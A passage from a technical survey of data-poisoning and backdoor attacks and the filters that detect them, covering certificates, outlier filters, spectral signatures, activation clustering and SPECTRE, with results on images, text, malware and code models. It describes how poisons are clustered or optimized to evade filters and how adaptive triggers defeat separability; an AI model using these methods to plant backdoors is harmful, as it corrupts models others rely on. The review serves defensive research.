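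The toy example has the same weakness. Thirty poisoned examples labeled $-1$ join the 50 clean negative ones, all at the same point on the horizontal axis. With true centroids, the slab filter removes any placed beyond 0.5. With estimated centroids, the poison makes up three eighths of its class and pulls the centroid toward it. Poison at 4.9 is exactly 4 units from the estimated centroid, which has moved to 0.9, so it passes the sphere filter. It also passes the slab filter, because the estimated centroids are now only 0.6 apart and the slab score has dropped to 2.4. The poison pulls on the weights with a force of 147, against 150 from the clean data. With one more poisoned example, the poison's pull exceeds that of the clean data, and the SVM gets every clean example wrong.

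With only five poisoned examples, the centroid hardly moves, and the slab stops them at about 0.87. The real data followed this pattern, with MNIST-1-7 still safe at poison rates up to 5%. Koh and colleagues, who allow at most 3% poison, also find these filters stable, because so few examples can't move a centroid far if the clean data is well clustered. They then built attacks that get past five kinds of detector without needing to move the centroid. Estimated centroids are therefore most dangerous when an attacker supplies a large share of the data or of one small class.

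Trusted data would solve the problem, as it did for Paudice and colleagues. Another option is to estimate the center with statistics that a minority of bad examples can't move far. Some later filters do this inside a neural network.

The certificate is also less rigorous when the centroids are estimated. The feasible set then depends on the poison, and a mixture of two acceptable attacks may not be acceptable itself, so the upper bound and the candidate attack are no longer guaranteed to converge. Steinhardt and colleagues still computed bounds for SVMs, using the fact that the worst attack needs at most four distinct locations, but these bounds may not match the attacks either.

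### Which harms the certificate covers

When a filter uses the true centroids, the certificate gives an approximate upper bound on a convex model's average loss on ordinary inputs. Two of its steps are approximations, and it requires clean data, which a defender facing a real attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare filters at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, and not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

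The restriction to convex models excludes deep neural networks. Training a network can end in any of many local minima, and an attacker might steer it into a bad one, so the defender's model could be worse than the minimum in the formula. The candidate attack can still be useful for testing such models, but the upper bound no longer holds.

A low average error also doesn't rule out concentrated harm. A model with 4% error can fail on every message from one sender, as long as those messages are rare.

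The certificate does not cover inputs that carry a trigger. Its first step replaces the loss on new inputs with the loss on clean training data, which makes sense only if both come from the same distribution, and triggered inputs come from a different one. In the toy example, the slab with $s = 6$ rejects the backdoor poison at $(-1.5, 3)$ because of its wrong label, not its trigger. With looser thresholds of $r = 4.5$ and $s = 9$, both filters accept the poison, and the certificate at 3% poison still guarantees an average loss of at most 0.06. That guarantee is correct because the backdoored SVM has zero loss on clean inputs, but the SVM also misclassifies every negative input that carries the trigger.

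Some later certificates do cover backdoors, but they come from changing how the model is trained rather than from filtering. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so one added example can affect only one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Ten added examples therefore cannot overturn a lead of 21 votes. The classifiers can be deep networks, and the guarantee applies to each input separately instead of to an average.

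The guarantee holds for any input, including one that contains a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this requires a trigger that would not already fool a model trained on clean data. The argument makes no assumption about what the poison looks like, so in principle it applies to a fluent trigger as well as to a patch of pixels.

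Levine and Feizi's defense tolerates little poison. It could certify at least half of the test images against 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues used 250 poisoned images to plant a backdoor in CIFAR-10. Certifying even one prediction against that many would require a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 classifiers. Each would train on roughly 100 of the 50,000 images, too few for most classifiers to learn much.

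*TextGuard* adapts the idea to text by dividing the words of each training sentence among the classifiers, so that most of them never see the trigger. Its guarantee holds only for triggers up to a certain length, so it suits a few inserted words better than a writing style or sentence structure, which can run through the whole text. Newer work on such guarantees includes *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), which uses knowledge of the networks' inner workings to calculate how voting ensembles perform in the worst case when an attacker changes labels, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which deals with backdoors directly.

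## Poisons built to stay inside the accepted region

An optimized poison lies far from the clean data only if the attacker has no reason to keep it close. Biggio and colleagues had no filter to avoid, and Paudice and colleagues tested their filter against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. The candidate attack that came with the 2017 certificate had to pass two filters, and it still nearly doubled the error on movie reviews. Koh and colleagues built three attacks to test whether an attacker could pass a wider range of filters, and all three worked on spam data.

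### Five filters and what can shift them

The defender in these experiments has no trusted data, and so must fit each filter to a training set that mixes clean and poisoned examples. Each filter then discards the 5% of each class with the highest outlier scores. The attacker adds at most 3% poison.

Two of the five filters are the sphere and the slab. A third trains a model on all the data, poison included, and discards the examples with the highest loss. The fourth uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of finding the few directions that account for most of a dataset. It assumes that clean data lie close to the space these directions span, so it scores an example by the length of the part that sticks out:

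$$s(x) = \|x - VV^\top x\|_2$$

The columns of $V$ are the chosen directions. Koh and colleagues kept just enough of them to leave 5% of the data's squared length unexplained. The last filter scores an example by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbor.

| Filter | What it computes from the training set | Can a few poisoned examples shift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid (sphere) | The average of each class | Very little, if the clean data is well clustered |
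| Slab | The same averages and the line between them | Little at a 3% poison rate, a lot at 30% |
| Training loss | A model trained on everything | Yes, because a successful attack changes this model |
| SVD | The main directions of the data | Yes, they can turn toward a group of poisoned examples |
| Nearest neighbors | Nothing, it keeps every example | Yes, poisoned examples can be each other's neighbors |

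Koh and colleagues call this division between sensitive and stable filters neither precise nor rigorous, but it explains most of what they found.

The toy SVM shows how badly the sensitive filters can fail. The clean data are again 50 examples at $(1.5, 0)$ labeled $+1$ and 50 at $(-1.5, 0)$ labeled $-1$. The attacker adds six examples at $(26, 0)$ labeled $-1$. Their total pull on the weights is $6 \times 26 = 156$, against 150 from the clean data, so the SVM misclassifies every clean example. Each poisoned example has a nearest-neighbor score of zero because the other five are at the same point, and an SVD score of zero because all the data lie on the horizontal axis. The SVM shifts just far enough to give the poison zero loss, while every clean example has a loss of about 1.06, so the loss filter would remove clean examples before poisoned ones.

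Distance to the centroid still detects the group. The six examples are about 25 units from their class centroid, while the clean ones are 3 units from it. The slab, with its earlier threshold of 6, would miss the six if used alone, because they pull their class centroid very close to the other class's centroid, which shrinks their slab score to 1.3.

### Staying together and staying inside

The attacks combine two ideas. The first is to place the poisoned examples close together, as in the toy example. Outlier detectors look for examples unlike the rest of the data, so an example with enough near-copies doesn't stand out. This works against the three sensitive filters. A defender could throw out exact duplicates, but the copies don't have to be exact.

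Koh and colleagues prove that crowding poisoned examples together doesn't weaken the attack on linear SVMs and logistic regression. If some set of poisoned examples produces a certain model, the same number or fewer, placed at only two locations (one per class), can produce the same model. The proof assumes that the accepted region is fixed and convex, and it allows fractional copies of examples.

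Crowding doesn't help against the two stable filters, the sphere and the slab, so the attacker instead treats the filter as a constraint and searches for the most harmful poison among the examples it accepts. This search is practical because the poison barely shifts the accepted region. Koh and colleagues could compute the region once from the clean data, ignore the shift, and still do nearly as much damage.

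### How much damage got through

With 3% poison, the strongest attack raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews, under whichever of the five filters did best. Koh and colleagues tested the filters only one at a time. Combining all five would probably add little, since the researchers built each attack to get past every filter.

Earlier attacks did much worse against the same filters. A gradient attack of the kind Biggio and colleagues introduced, modified to satisfy the sphere and slab constraints, never raised the Enron error above 10%. A somewhat improved version of the 2017 candidate attack reached 10% against the loss filter, which targets the kind of high-loss examples this attack adds. Koh and colleagues call the older attacks ineffective, which slightly overstates the filters' success, since 10% is still more than three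 times the error without poison.

The filters also had some effect on the new attacks, judging by the 35% error that Suya and colleagues measured on Enron with no filters. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the sphere filter was essential because an attacker can do unlimited damage without it. The slab and loss filters each reduced the error by a few percentage points on some datasets. Removing the nearest-neighbor and SVD filters would have made no difference.

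Images again held up better than text. The one attack tested on photographs of dogs and fish raised the error from 1% to 8%, and it had almost no effect on the digits 1 and 7. But on all ten MNIST digits, 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

The attacker's knowledge of the training method matters a great deal against the loss filter. When the defender trained with a different loss function, or stopped after a single pass through the data, this filter substantially reduced the damage from all three attacks. The other four filters did no better than before. A stronger penalty on large weights generally raised the error under the sphere filter. The penalty limits the influence of any single example, but the penalized model could no longer fit both the poison and the clean data.

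The text poisons were also only lists of word counts. The counts had to be whole numbers, but the words did not have to form a sentence, so a person reading them might have noticed something wrong. Koh and colleagues set this aside because they were interested in datasets too large for anyone to read.

### Poison aimed at a single image

An attacker who wants to change only one prediction needs much less leverage. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) alters training images so that a network trained on them will misclassify one chosen test image. The labels stay correct and the changes are hard to see. Training on the altered images changes the network's weights in roughly the same way as training on the chosen image with a wrong label would. The attack succeeded in about 90% of trials on a standard network when 1% of CIFAR-10 was altered.

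They then tried an outlier filter on a version with 4% of the images altered. The attack alters images from a single CIFAR-10 class, so 2,000 of that class's 5,000 images carried poison. Discarding 10% of the class removed 248 poisoned images and 252 clean ones, while random removal would have caught about 200 poisoned images. Discarding 20% caught 467, against about 400 by chance. The filter did slightly better than guessing, but even at 20% more than three quarters of the poison remained.

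The test is harsh on the defense in one respect, because poison that makes up 40% of a class strongly influences what counts as normal for that class. However, Geiping and colleagues also plotted how far the images lie from the class centroid in the network's internal features, and the distances were distributed similarly for poisoned and clean images.

Another measurement might still separate these poisons from clean data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) examined gradients, the direction in which each example pushes the network during training. It found that only 8% of 500 such poisons were needed for the attack to work, and that early in training the gradients of these few moved away from those of the rest of their class and from each other. Discarding the examples with the highest loss missed them. The paper's method, EPIC, repeatedly discards examples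 with isolated gradients.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, later tested EPIC against the *Witches' Brew* attack on CIFAR-10. EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 75–100%, depending on how strongly the images were altered, to 5–10%. But it also discarded about 40% of the training set, and accuracy dropped from 95% to 88%. It removed only about 60 of the 500 poisons, while discarding the same number of images at random would have removed about 200. This fits the claim that only a few poisons matter and that the others sit in dense groups, which EPIC does not remove. Losing so much of the data may also have weakened the attack.

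### Mislabeled near-copies in malware data

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested several of these filters on programs that learn to recognize malware. Such detectors often learn from files labeled by antivirus software. The attacker exploits this to get near-copies of a chosen file into the training set with the wrong label, so that the detector later misjudges the original. The near-copies stay close together, but they are not optimized poisons, because the attacker doesn't compute them from the detector's loss or even need to know which detector it is.

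Yang and colleagues chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets and added 100 poisoned files for each, about 3.7% of the training set. They applied each filter separately to eight kinds of detector, discarding the most suspicious 5% of each class. The spectral filter is the one that Tran and colleagues designed for backdoors. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained detectors still misclassified:

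| Filter | Labels from Microsoft Defender | Labels from 13 antivirus engines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% |
| Spectral signatures | 93% | 87% |
| Sphere and slab | 90% | 86% |
| Training loss | 89% | 82% |

Some of these averages differ by a point or two from the mean of the eight detectors' individual results, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The loss filter had the best single result, reducing the share to 55% for one detector that treats files as images.

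Discarding 5% of each class removed about 4,000 files, enough to include all 3,000 poisoned ones. The filters must therefore have ranked thousands of ordinary files as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues also tried Levine and Feizi's voting defense with five classifiers, and between 86% and 89% of the attacks still succeeded. A hundred copies can easily reach all five classifiers, so the defense's guarantee provides no protection here.

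Koh and colleagues had found that examples with flipped labels did much less harm than their own attacks, but they were trying to raise the overall error. This attacker wants 60 particular files misclassified, and the detectors' overall performance barely changed.

Yang and colleagues suggest that dataset builders look for groups of very similar files and limit their number or weight in training, though they did not test the idea. It is almost the opposite of outlier removal, since it treats many close neighbors as the warning sign.

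### Comparing with confirmed poison

Two methods from 2026 move away from asking whether an example is unusual. Han and colleagues assume that an investigation has already confirmed a few examples as poisoned and a few as clean. In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, this verified set $G$ has 22 images, two clean ones from each class and two poisons. A network trained on a different image collection turns every image into a vector $z$. The method then estimates the chance that an image is poisoned from its similarity to the verified ones:

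$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(z, z_j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The defender discards everything that scores 0.5 or more. Clustering poisons together to evade an outlier filter makes them easier to find this way, because one confirmed example leads the defender to the others.

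On CIFAR-10, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisons for each of three attacks that aim at a single image, including the one from *Witches' Brew*. It discarded no more than 2% of the training set, and at most 5% of the attacks still succeeded. But accuracy fell from 95% to about 90% for networks trained from scratch, a large drop for so few discarded images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only about half the poisons, and four backdoor attacks that succeed around 90% of the time or more without the defense still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

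The two confirmed poisons are hard to get. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of such poisons. The method is therefore most useful after an incident, when someone has traced a failure to particular training examples. It is also sensitive to the choice of clean examples. When these were not balanced across the classes, it discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

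### Judging examples together

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use no verified examples. Their starting point is that a small amount of poison can change a large model only if the poisoned examples push it in the same direction. They argue that this tends to leave a pattern across the dataset even when every example looks fine by itself.

The method works on images paired with text. For each pair, it measures whether images that look alike also have similar texts, how often a phrase recurs across the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes the text fit its neighbors better. It ranks all the pairs in several ways and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking. It then uses recurring phrases or sharp drops in the scores to decide which group to remove and how large it is.

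Across 19 attack setups, this removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 of them, the attack's success measure fell to 1% or less. In one setup, however, the method found 91% of the poison and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as before.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the method works, and found that hiding the poison sometimes weakened the attack severely and sometimes fairly little. For one backdoor attack, varying both the images and the wording cut the share of poison found to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate with no defense from 87% to 8%. For another, using two alternative phrasings cut the share found from 100% to 13% and raised the success rate after filtering from under 2% to 16%.

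The method has more trouble with small amounts of poison. For the first of those two attacks, it missed the poison at every rate tested below 5%, a range that includes the 3% Koh and colleagues allowed their attacker. On datasets with no poison, it still removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several.

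## Looking for poison in a network's internal representations

A one-pixel trigger barely changes a raw image, but it must have a large effect inside a network that has learned the backdoor. A picture of a plane still shows wings and sky after the attacker adds the trigger, so the network can label it "bird" only if the pixel outweighs those features. Tran and colleagues therefore looked for poison in the network's representations, the vectors of internal activations it computes for its inputs. They argue that training amplifies any feature that strongly predicts a label, so poisoned examples may form a separate group in the representations even if they are mixed in with clean ones in the raw inputs.

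Two comparisons support looking for poison in internal representations rather than in raw images. Tran and colleagues tried their filter on raw images and found the signal too weak, even without the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger during training. Chen and colleagues split each class of MNIST digits into two groups and checked whether one group was the poison. They measured success by F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the poison and flags little else. With 10% of each class poisoned, grouping by pixels scored 16%, while grouping by activations scored nearly 100%. With 33% poisoned, the pixel score rose to 86%, so raw images contain a usable signal when there is enough poison.

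### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues call their filter spectral signatures. The defender trains a network on the whole untrusted dataset, picks a late layer, and works through one class at a time. If $R(x_i)$ is the representation of example $x_i$ and $\widehat{R}$ is the class average, the centered vectors $R(x_i) - \widehat{R}$ form the rows of a matrix. The top right singular vector $v$ of that matrix is the direction in which the class spreads out most. Each example's outlier score is its squared position along this direction:

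$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\widehat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker targeted, so they discard the same number of examples from every class, starting with the highest scores, and train a new network from scratch on the rest. The number discarded per class is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples expected in a class. To guard against 500 poisoned images per class, for example, the defender discards 750 from each.

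A tight group of poisoned examples could escape the SVD filter that Koh and colleagues tested by shifting the main directions of the data toward itself. The same shift makes the group easier to detect with the spectral score, which measures position along the main direction. If the raw inputs served as representations, the six poisoned examples in the previous section's toy attack would have spectral scores of about 603, compared with 9 for the clean examples in their class.

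The main experiments cover eight pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, each tested with 250 and with 500 poisoned images (5% and 10% of a class). The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes. Before filtering, the attacks succeeded on 74% to nearly 100% of triggered test images. The filter left at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images, and between 0 and 57 of the 250. After retraining, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a cleanly trained network makes the same mistake. Clean accuracy stayed at 92–93%.

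The filter missed more poison when the backdoor was weaker. With 250 poisoned images, it left none in the four attacks that succeeded more than 97% of the time, and 57 in the one that succeeded 74% of the time. This fits the amplification argument, since a network that relies less on the trigger should represent the trigger less strongly. The 57 leftover images did little harm because there were too few to implant the backdoor again.

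The method works only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones more than the clean ones differ from each other. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of "pets". The filter left no poisoned images when the attack targeted pets, and at most 6 when the attacker disguised pets as cars. They reported results for the layer where the filter removed the most poison on average, which a real defender couldn't identify without knowing which images were poisoned. But the filter also worked at many of the later layers and on a second type of network.

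### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees separation. Let the clean representations in a class have mean $\mu_D$ and the poisoned ones $\mu_W$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poison's share of the class, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

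If it holds, some threshold on distance from the class average along $v$ separates the two groups, with less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones within it.

The poison's share matters because of how a mixture spreads out. With $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$, the covariance of the whole class is

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

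The last term is the extra variance that comes from having two centers instead of one. Along the line between the centers it equals $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$, and at right angles to that line it is zero. Once it is several times larger than $\sigma^2$, the direction of greatest spread has to point roughly from one center to the other, and the scores pick out the poison. A smaller share of poison adds less variance, so the centers must be further apart:

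| Poison's share of the class | Poisoned images in a class of 5,000 | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | about 11σ |
| 1% | 50 | about 24σ |
| 0.1% | 5 | about 77σ |

These distances are sufficient but not necessary. Tran and colleagues did not look for the smallest constant that could replace the 6, and their figures for two attacks show that the filter can work at much shorter distances. Adding the poison moved the class average by 6.2 units in one attack and 7.3 in the other. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, each shift is one eleventh of the distance between the groups, so the distances were about 68 and 81 units. These are only 4.0 and 5.6 times the standard deviation of the clean images in the direction in which they vary most, whereas the lemma requires at least 8.1 times. Yet the filter left no more than 7 of 500 poisoned images in any attack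 of this kind.

So 50 poisoned images that lie 10σ away may still be easy to find, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it. The lemma also assumes that the gap exists, so researchers have to test each kind of attack experimentally to see whether training produces one.

### Splitting each class in two

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, also begins by training a network on the untrusted data. The defender records the last hidden layer's activations for every example, groups them by class, and reduces each example's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a standard dimension-reduction technique. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters by finding two centers and assigning each example to the nearer one.

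K-means always returns two clusters, whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs a way to tell whether the split means anything. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst in their experiments. A cluster is suspicious if it is no larger than the most poison the defender thinks an attacker could have added.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the other one. It is near 0 when the division is arbitrary and near 1 when the clusters are far apart. They suggest treating scores above 0.10 to 0.15 as a sign of poison.
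- **Reclassification.** The defender trains another network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the examples left out. Clean examples should mostly get the labels they already had. Poisoned ones should mostly get the label of the class they came from, because the new network has never seen the trigger.

Reclassification takes another round of training, but it was the most reliable method. In one class of warning signs, about 30% of the images were poisoned. The silhouette score was still 0.09, the same as without poison, and the 71 to 29 split was close to that of some clean classes. The new network, however, assigned 99% of the excluded images to the classes they had come from.

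Chen and colleagues also tested the method on text, using a classifier of movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They took positive reviews, added the same made-up signature to the end of each, labeled them negative, and put them in the training set, where they amounted to 10% of the negative class. Clustering divided that class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews and identified the poison with 100% accuracy and an F1 score of 100%. All three tests gave clear answers:

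| Measurement | Negative class with poison | Negative class without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews in the smaller cluster | 9% | 44% |
| Silhouette score | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Excluded reviews that the new network called negative | 5% | 100% |

The list of the small cluster's most characteristic words included the signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews. Someone checking the data could have spotted the attack from that list alone.

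This was an easy test, and Chen and colleagues describe it as an initial exploration. Every poisoned review contained the same string, which ordinary reviews lack, so counting unusual strings in each class would probably have worked too. Syntax and style triggers leave no such string, and a later clustering filter called CUBE had to deal with those. The share of poison was also large, never less than 10% of a class in their tests. On traffic signs, they could not implant a backdoor with only 10%.

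They suggest that the clusters separate because the network has learned to tell the original class from the target class. A 9 with a trigger and the label 0 still activates the network somewhat as an ordinary 9 does. When they merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class, the network had no reason to tell those digits apart, but clustering still separated the poison from the rest. If this explanation is right, the separation depends largely on the wrong label, and clustering should be less reliable when poisoned examples have correct labels.

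### Rescaling the clean data first

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that a backdoor can work with too few poisoned images for the spectral signatures filter to remove it. With a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, 125 poisoned images gave the attack a 63% success rate. Between about 64 and 256 poisoned images, the filter discarded so many clean images and so few poisoned ones that the attack succeeded more often than with no filter. With 512 or more, the filter removed the backdoor completely. Tran and colleagues got better results from the filter with 250 poisoned images, so the upper end of the range where it fails depends on the attack.

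The filter fails here because the class may vary most in a direction unrelated to the trigger. Suppose the clean images in a class have a standard deviation of 10 in some harmless direction, such as background brightness, and of 1 in the trigger direction. Poison makes up 5% of the class and lies 6 units away in the trigger direction. It raises the variance there from 1 to about 2.7, but the variance in the harmless direction is 100, so the spectral score measures background brightness. The poison would have to be about 46 units away for the trigger direction to have the largest variance. A defender who knew the trigger direction could separate the poison from the clean images almost perfectly at 6 units.

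SPECTRE solves this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the trigger direction then stands out with a variance of 2.7. But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and whitening with the covariance of the whole class would reduce the variance in the trigger direction to 1 as well. Hayase and colleagues therefore use robust estimates of the mean and covariance, which a minority of bad examples cannot distort much.

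These estimates need a lot of data. The representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only about 5,000 images, so Hayase and colleagues reduced the data to a small number of main directions. Keeping too few directions may lose the one containing the trigger, while keeping too many makes the robust estimate unreliable. In one test, it could fail completely with 60 directions. They give a procedure for choosing the number. The estimator's guarantee also assumes that clean representations follow a normal distribution, which is only an approximation.

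After whitening, the poison may stand out in one direction or in several, so they score each whitened vector $\tilde h_i$ with a compromise:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the whitened data, including the poison. With $\alpha = 0$, every direction counts equally and the score is proportional to squared distance from the center. As $\alpha$ grows, directions with more variance than expected get more weight, until only the direction with the most variance matters. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after filtering with each of three versions of the score. In two of the attacks, different poisoned images carried different trigger pixels, which spreads the signal over several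 directions.

| Poisoned images | Different trigger pixels | Left by distance (α = 0) | Left by SPECTRE (α = 4) | Left by top direction (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 250 | 2 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 62 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

SPECTRE removed the backdoor in the one-pixel attack that had defeated the original filter, at every number of poisoned images tested. Like spectral signatures, it needs an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It also needs to identify the target class, and Hayase and colleagues provide a separate step for this.

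### Whether poison has to separate

All three filters rely on the latent separability assumption, which is that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate groups in the representations of a network trained on poisoned data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that detecting poisoned examples is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. The filters should therefore be judged by how often this particular assumption holds.

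*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) describes an early counterexample. The poisoned images are correctly labeled pictures from the target class and don't show the trigger. They are changed slightly so that a network's features for each one resemble those of a triggered image from another class. After the victim fine-tuned the last layer of a downloaded, pretrained network on the poisoned data to distinguish two classes, accuracy on triggered images was 44%, compared with 99% for a network without poison. Accuracy on clean images remained at 98%.

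They tested spectral signatures in a favorable setting, where the defender already knew the target class. That class contained 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter discarded 135. It removed no poisoned images in eight of ten class pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Discarding 135 images at random would have removed about 15 poisoned ones, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs.

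This result doesn't directly contradict the amplification argument. Only the last layer was trained on the poison, and the representations came from earlier layers, so training couldn't have amplified anything in them. The result does show that defenders can't rely on the filter when they fine-tune only the last layer, a common way to use a downloaded network. The attack was weaker when Saha and colleagues trained three layers instead of one and used a version of the attack built on earlier features, with accuracy on triggered images at 65% instead of 50%. They did not report a filter test for that case.

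Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) posed a more direct challenge in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, where victims train the whole network from scratch. They consider two reasons why poison usually separates from clean data. The trigger may produce a signal strong enough to override everything else in the image, or the network may learn a shortcut for triggered images that is unrelated to how it recognizes ordinary ones. Their attacks weaken both effects by leaving the correct labels on some of the triggered images, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image.

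They compared these two adaptive attacks with six existing ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 mislabeled or otherwise harmful images, or 0.3% of the training set. They tested the three filters above and SCAn, which also checks whether a class contains two groups.

| Filter | Poison removed, six existing attacks | Poison removed, two adaptive attacks | Success of the adaptive attacks after filtering |
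|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77% and 98% |
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% and 10% | 62% and 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 76% and 98% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 78% and 98% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% and 0% | 69% and 95% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from the existing attacks and only 0.2% of the clean images. It caught all the poison in an attack that used correct labels. Activation clustering was much less dependable than Chen and colleagues' results suggest. In three of the six attacks, it removed about a third of the poison. Each figure is an average of three runs, so it probably found the poison in one run and missed it in the other two. Poison made up only about 3% of a class in these tests, far less than Chen and colleagues had used. Even on a clean dataset, spectral signatures discarded 15% of the images and lowered accuracy from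 92% to 91%.

The adaptive attacks show that a backdoor can work without the separation these filters need, but not that poisoned and clean representations can be identical. Qi and colleagues still found a smaller difference between the groups when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best dividing line. It is not known whether an attacker who controls only the data can eliminate this difference. Hiding also lowered one attack's success rate to 77%, from 89% for the ordinary attack it was based on. Both attacks became much easier to detect when the number of harmful images reached 1,000.

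*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (2025) observes that newer attacks can easily break the separation between poisoned and clean samples, so it uses a method based on influence instead. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) criticize most filters because the defender lets the attack succeed and only then inspects the damaged model. They want the defender to take a more active part from the start.

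### Representation filters on computer code

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends testing beyond image recognition to models trained on computer code, which either summarize a function in words or predict its name. One trigger is a fixed piece of code that never does anything, and another is dead code that varies between examples according to a grammar. A third, adaptive trigger renames variables, choosing different names for each function. All three leave the program's behavior unchanged.

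When Yang and colleagues discarded exactly as many examples as were poisoned, spectral signatures found the following shares of the poison, averaged over three settings of the filter:

| Trigger | Summarizing functions | Predicting names |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 95% | 89% |
| Varying dead code | 95% | 75% |
| Adaptive variable names | 1% | 30% |

Lower poison rates generally made detection harder, as the lemma would suggest. In the name-prediction task with varying dead code, the filter found 87% of the poison at a 5% poison rate, 12% at 1%, and none at 0.5%.

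Activation clustering failed for all three triggers, including the fixed one. In one summarization test with 5% poison, the smaller cluster contained 46% of the dataset and no poisoned examples. In the movie reviews, by contrast, a fixed signature was easy to find. One likely reason is that summaries don't fall into classes. With a classifier, the defense can compare poison with other examples that have the same label, but here it has to compare poison with every kind of function in the dataset. Instruction datasets for language models have the same problem.

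These studies mostly borrowed the settings of the filter from earlier work. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, asked whether better settings would help. They used the same three types of trigger on models that summarize Python functions, and varied the number of singular vectors in the score, the model that supplies the representations, and the share of data discarded. The usual choice is to use ten vectors and discard 1.5 times the poison rate. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poison rate of 1%. With a filter, the success rates were:

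| Trigger | Poison rate | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Varying | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Varying | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Varying | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues say that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine cases, although a different setting lowered the attack's success in only five. The improvement was sometimes large, so some of the earlier failures on code were due to poor tuning. But the best settings are chosen after the fact by measuring the attack's success, and a defender who could measure that would already know the trigger.

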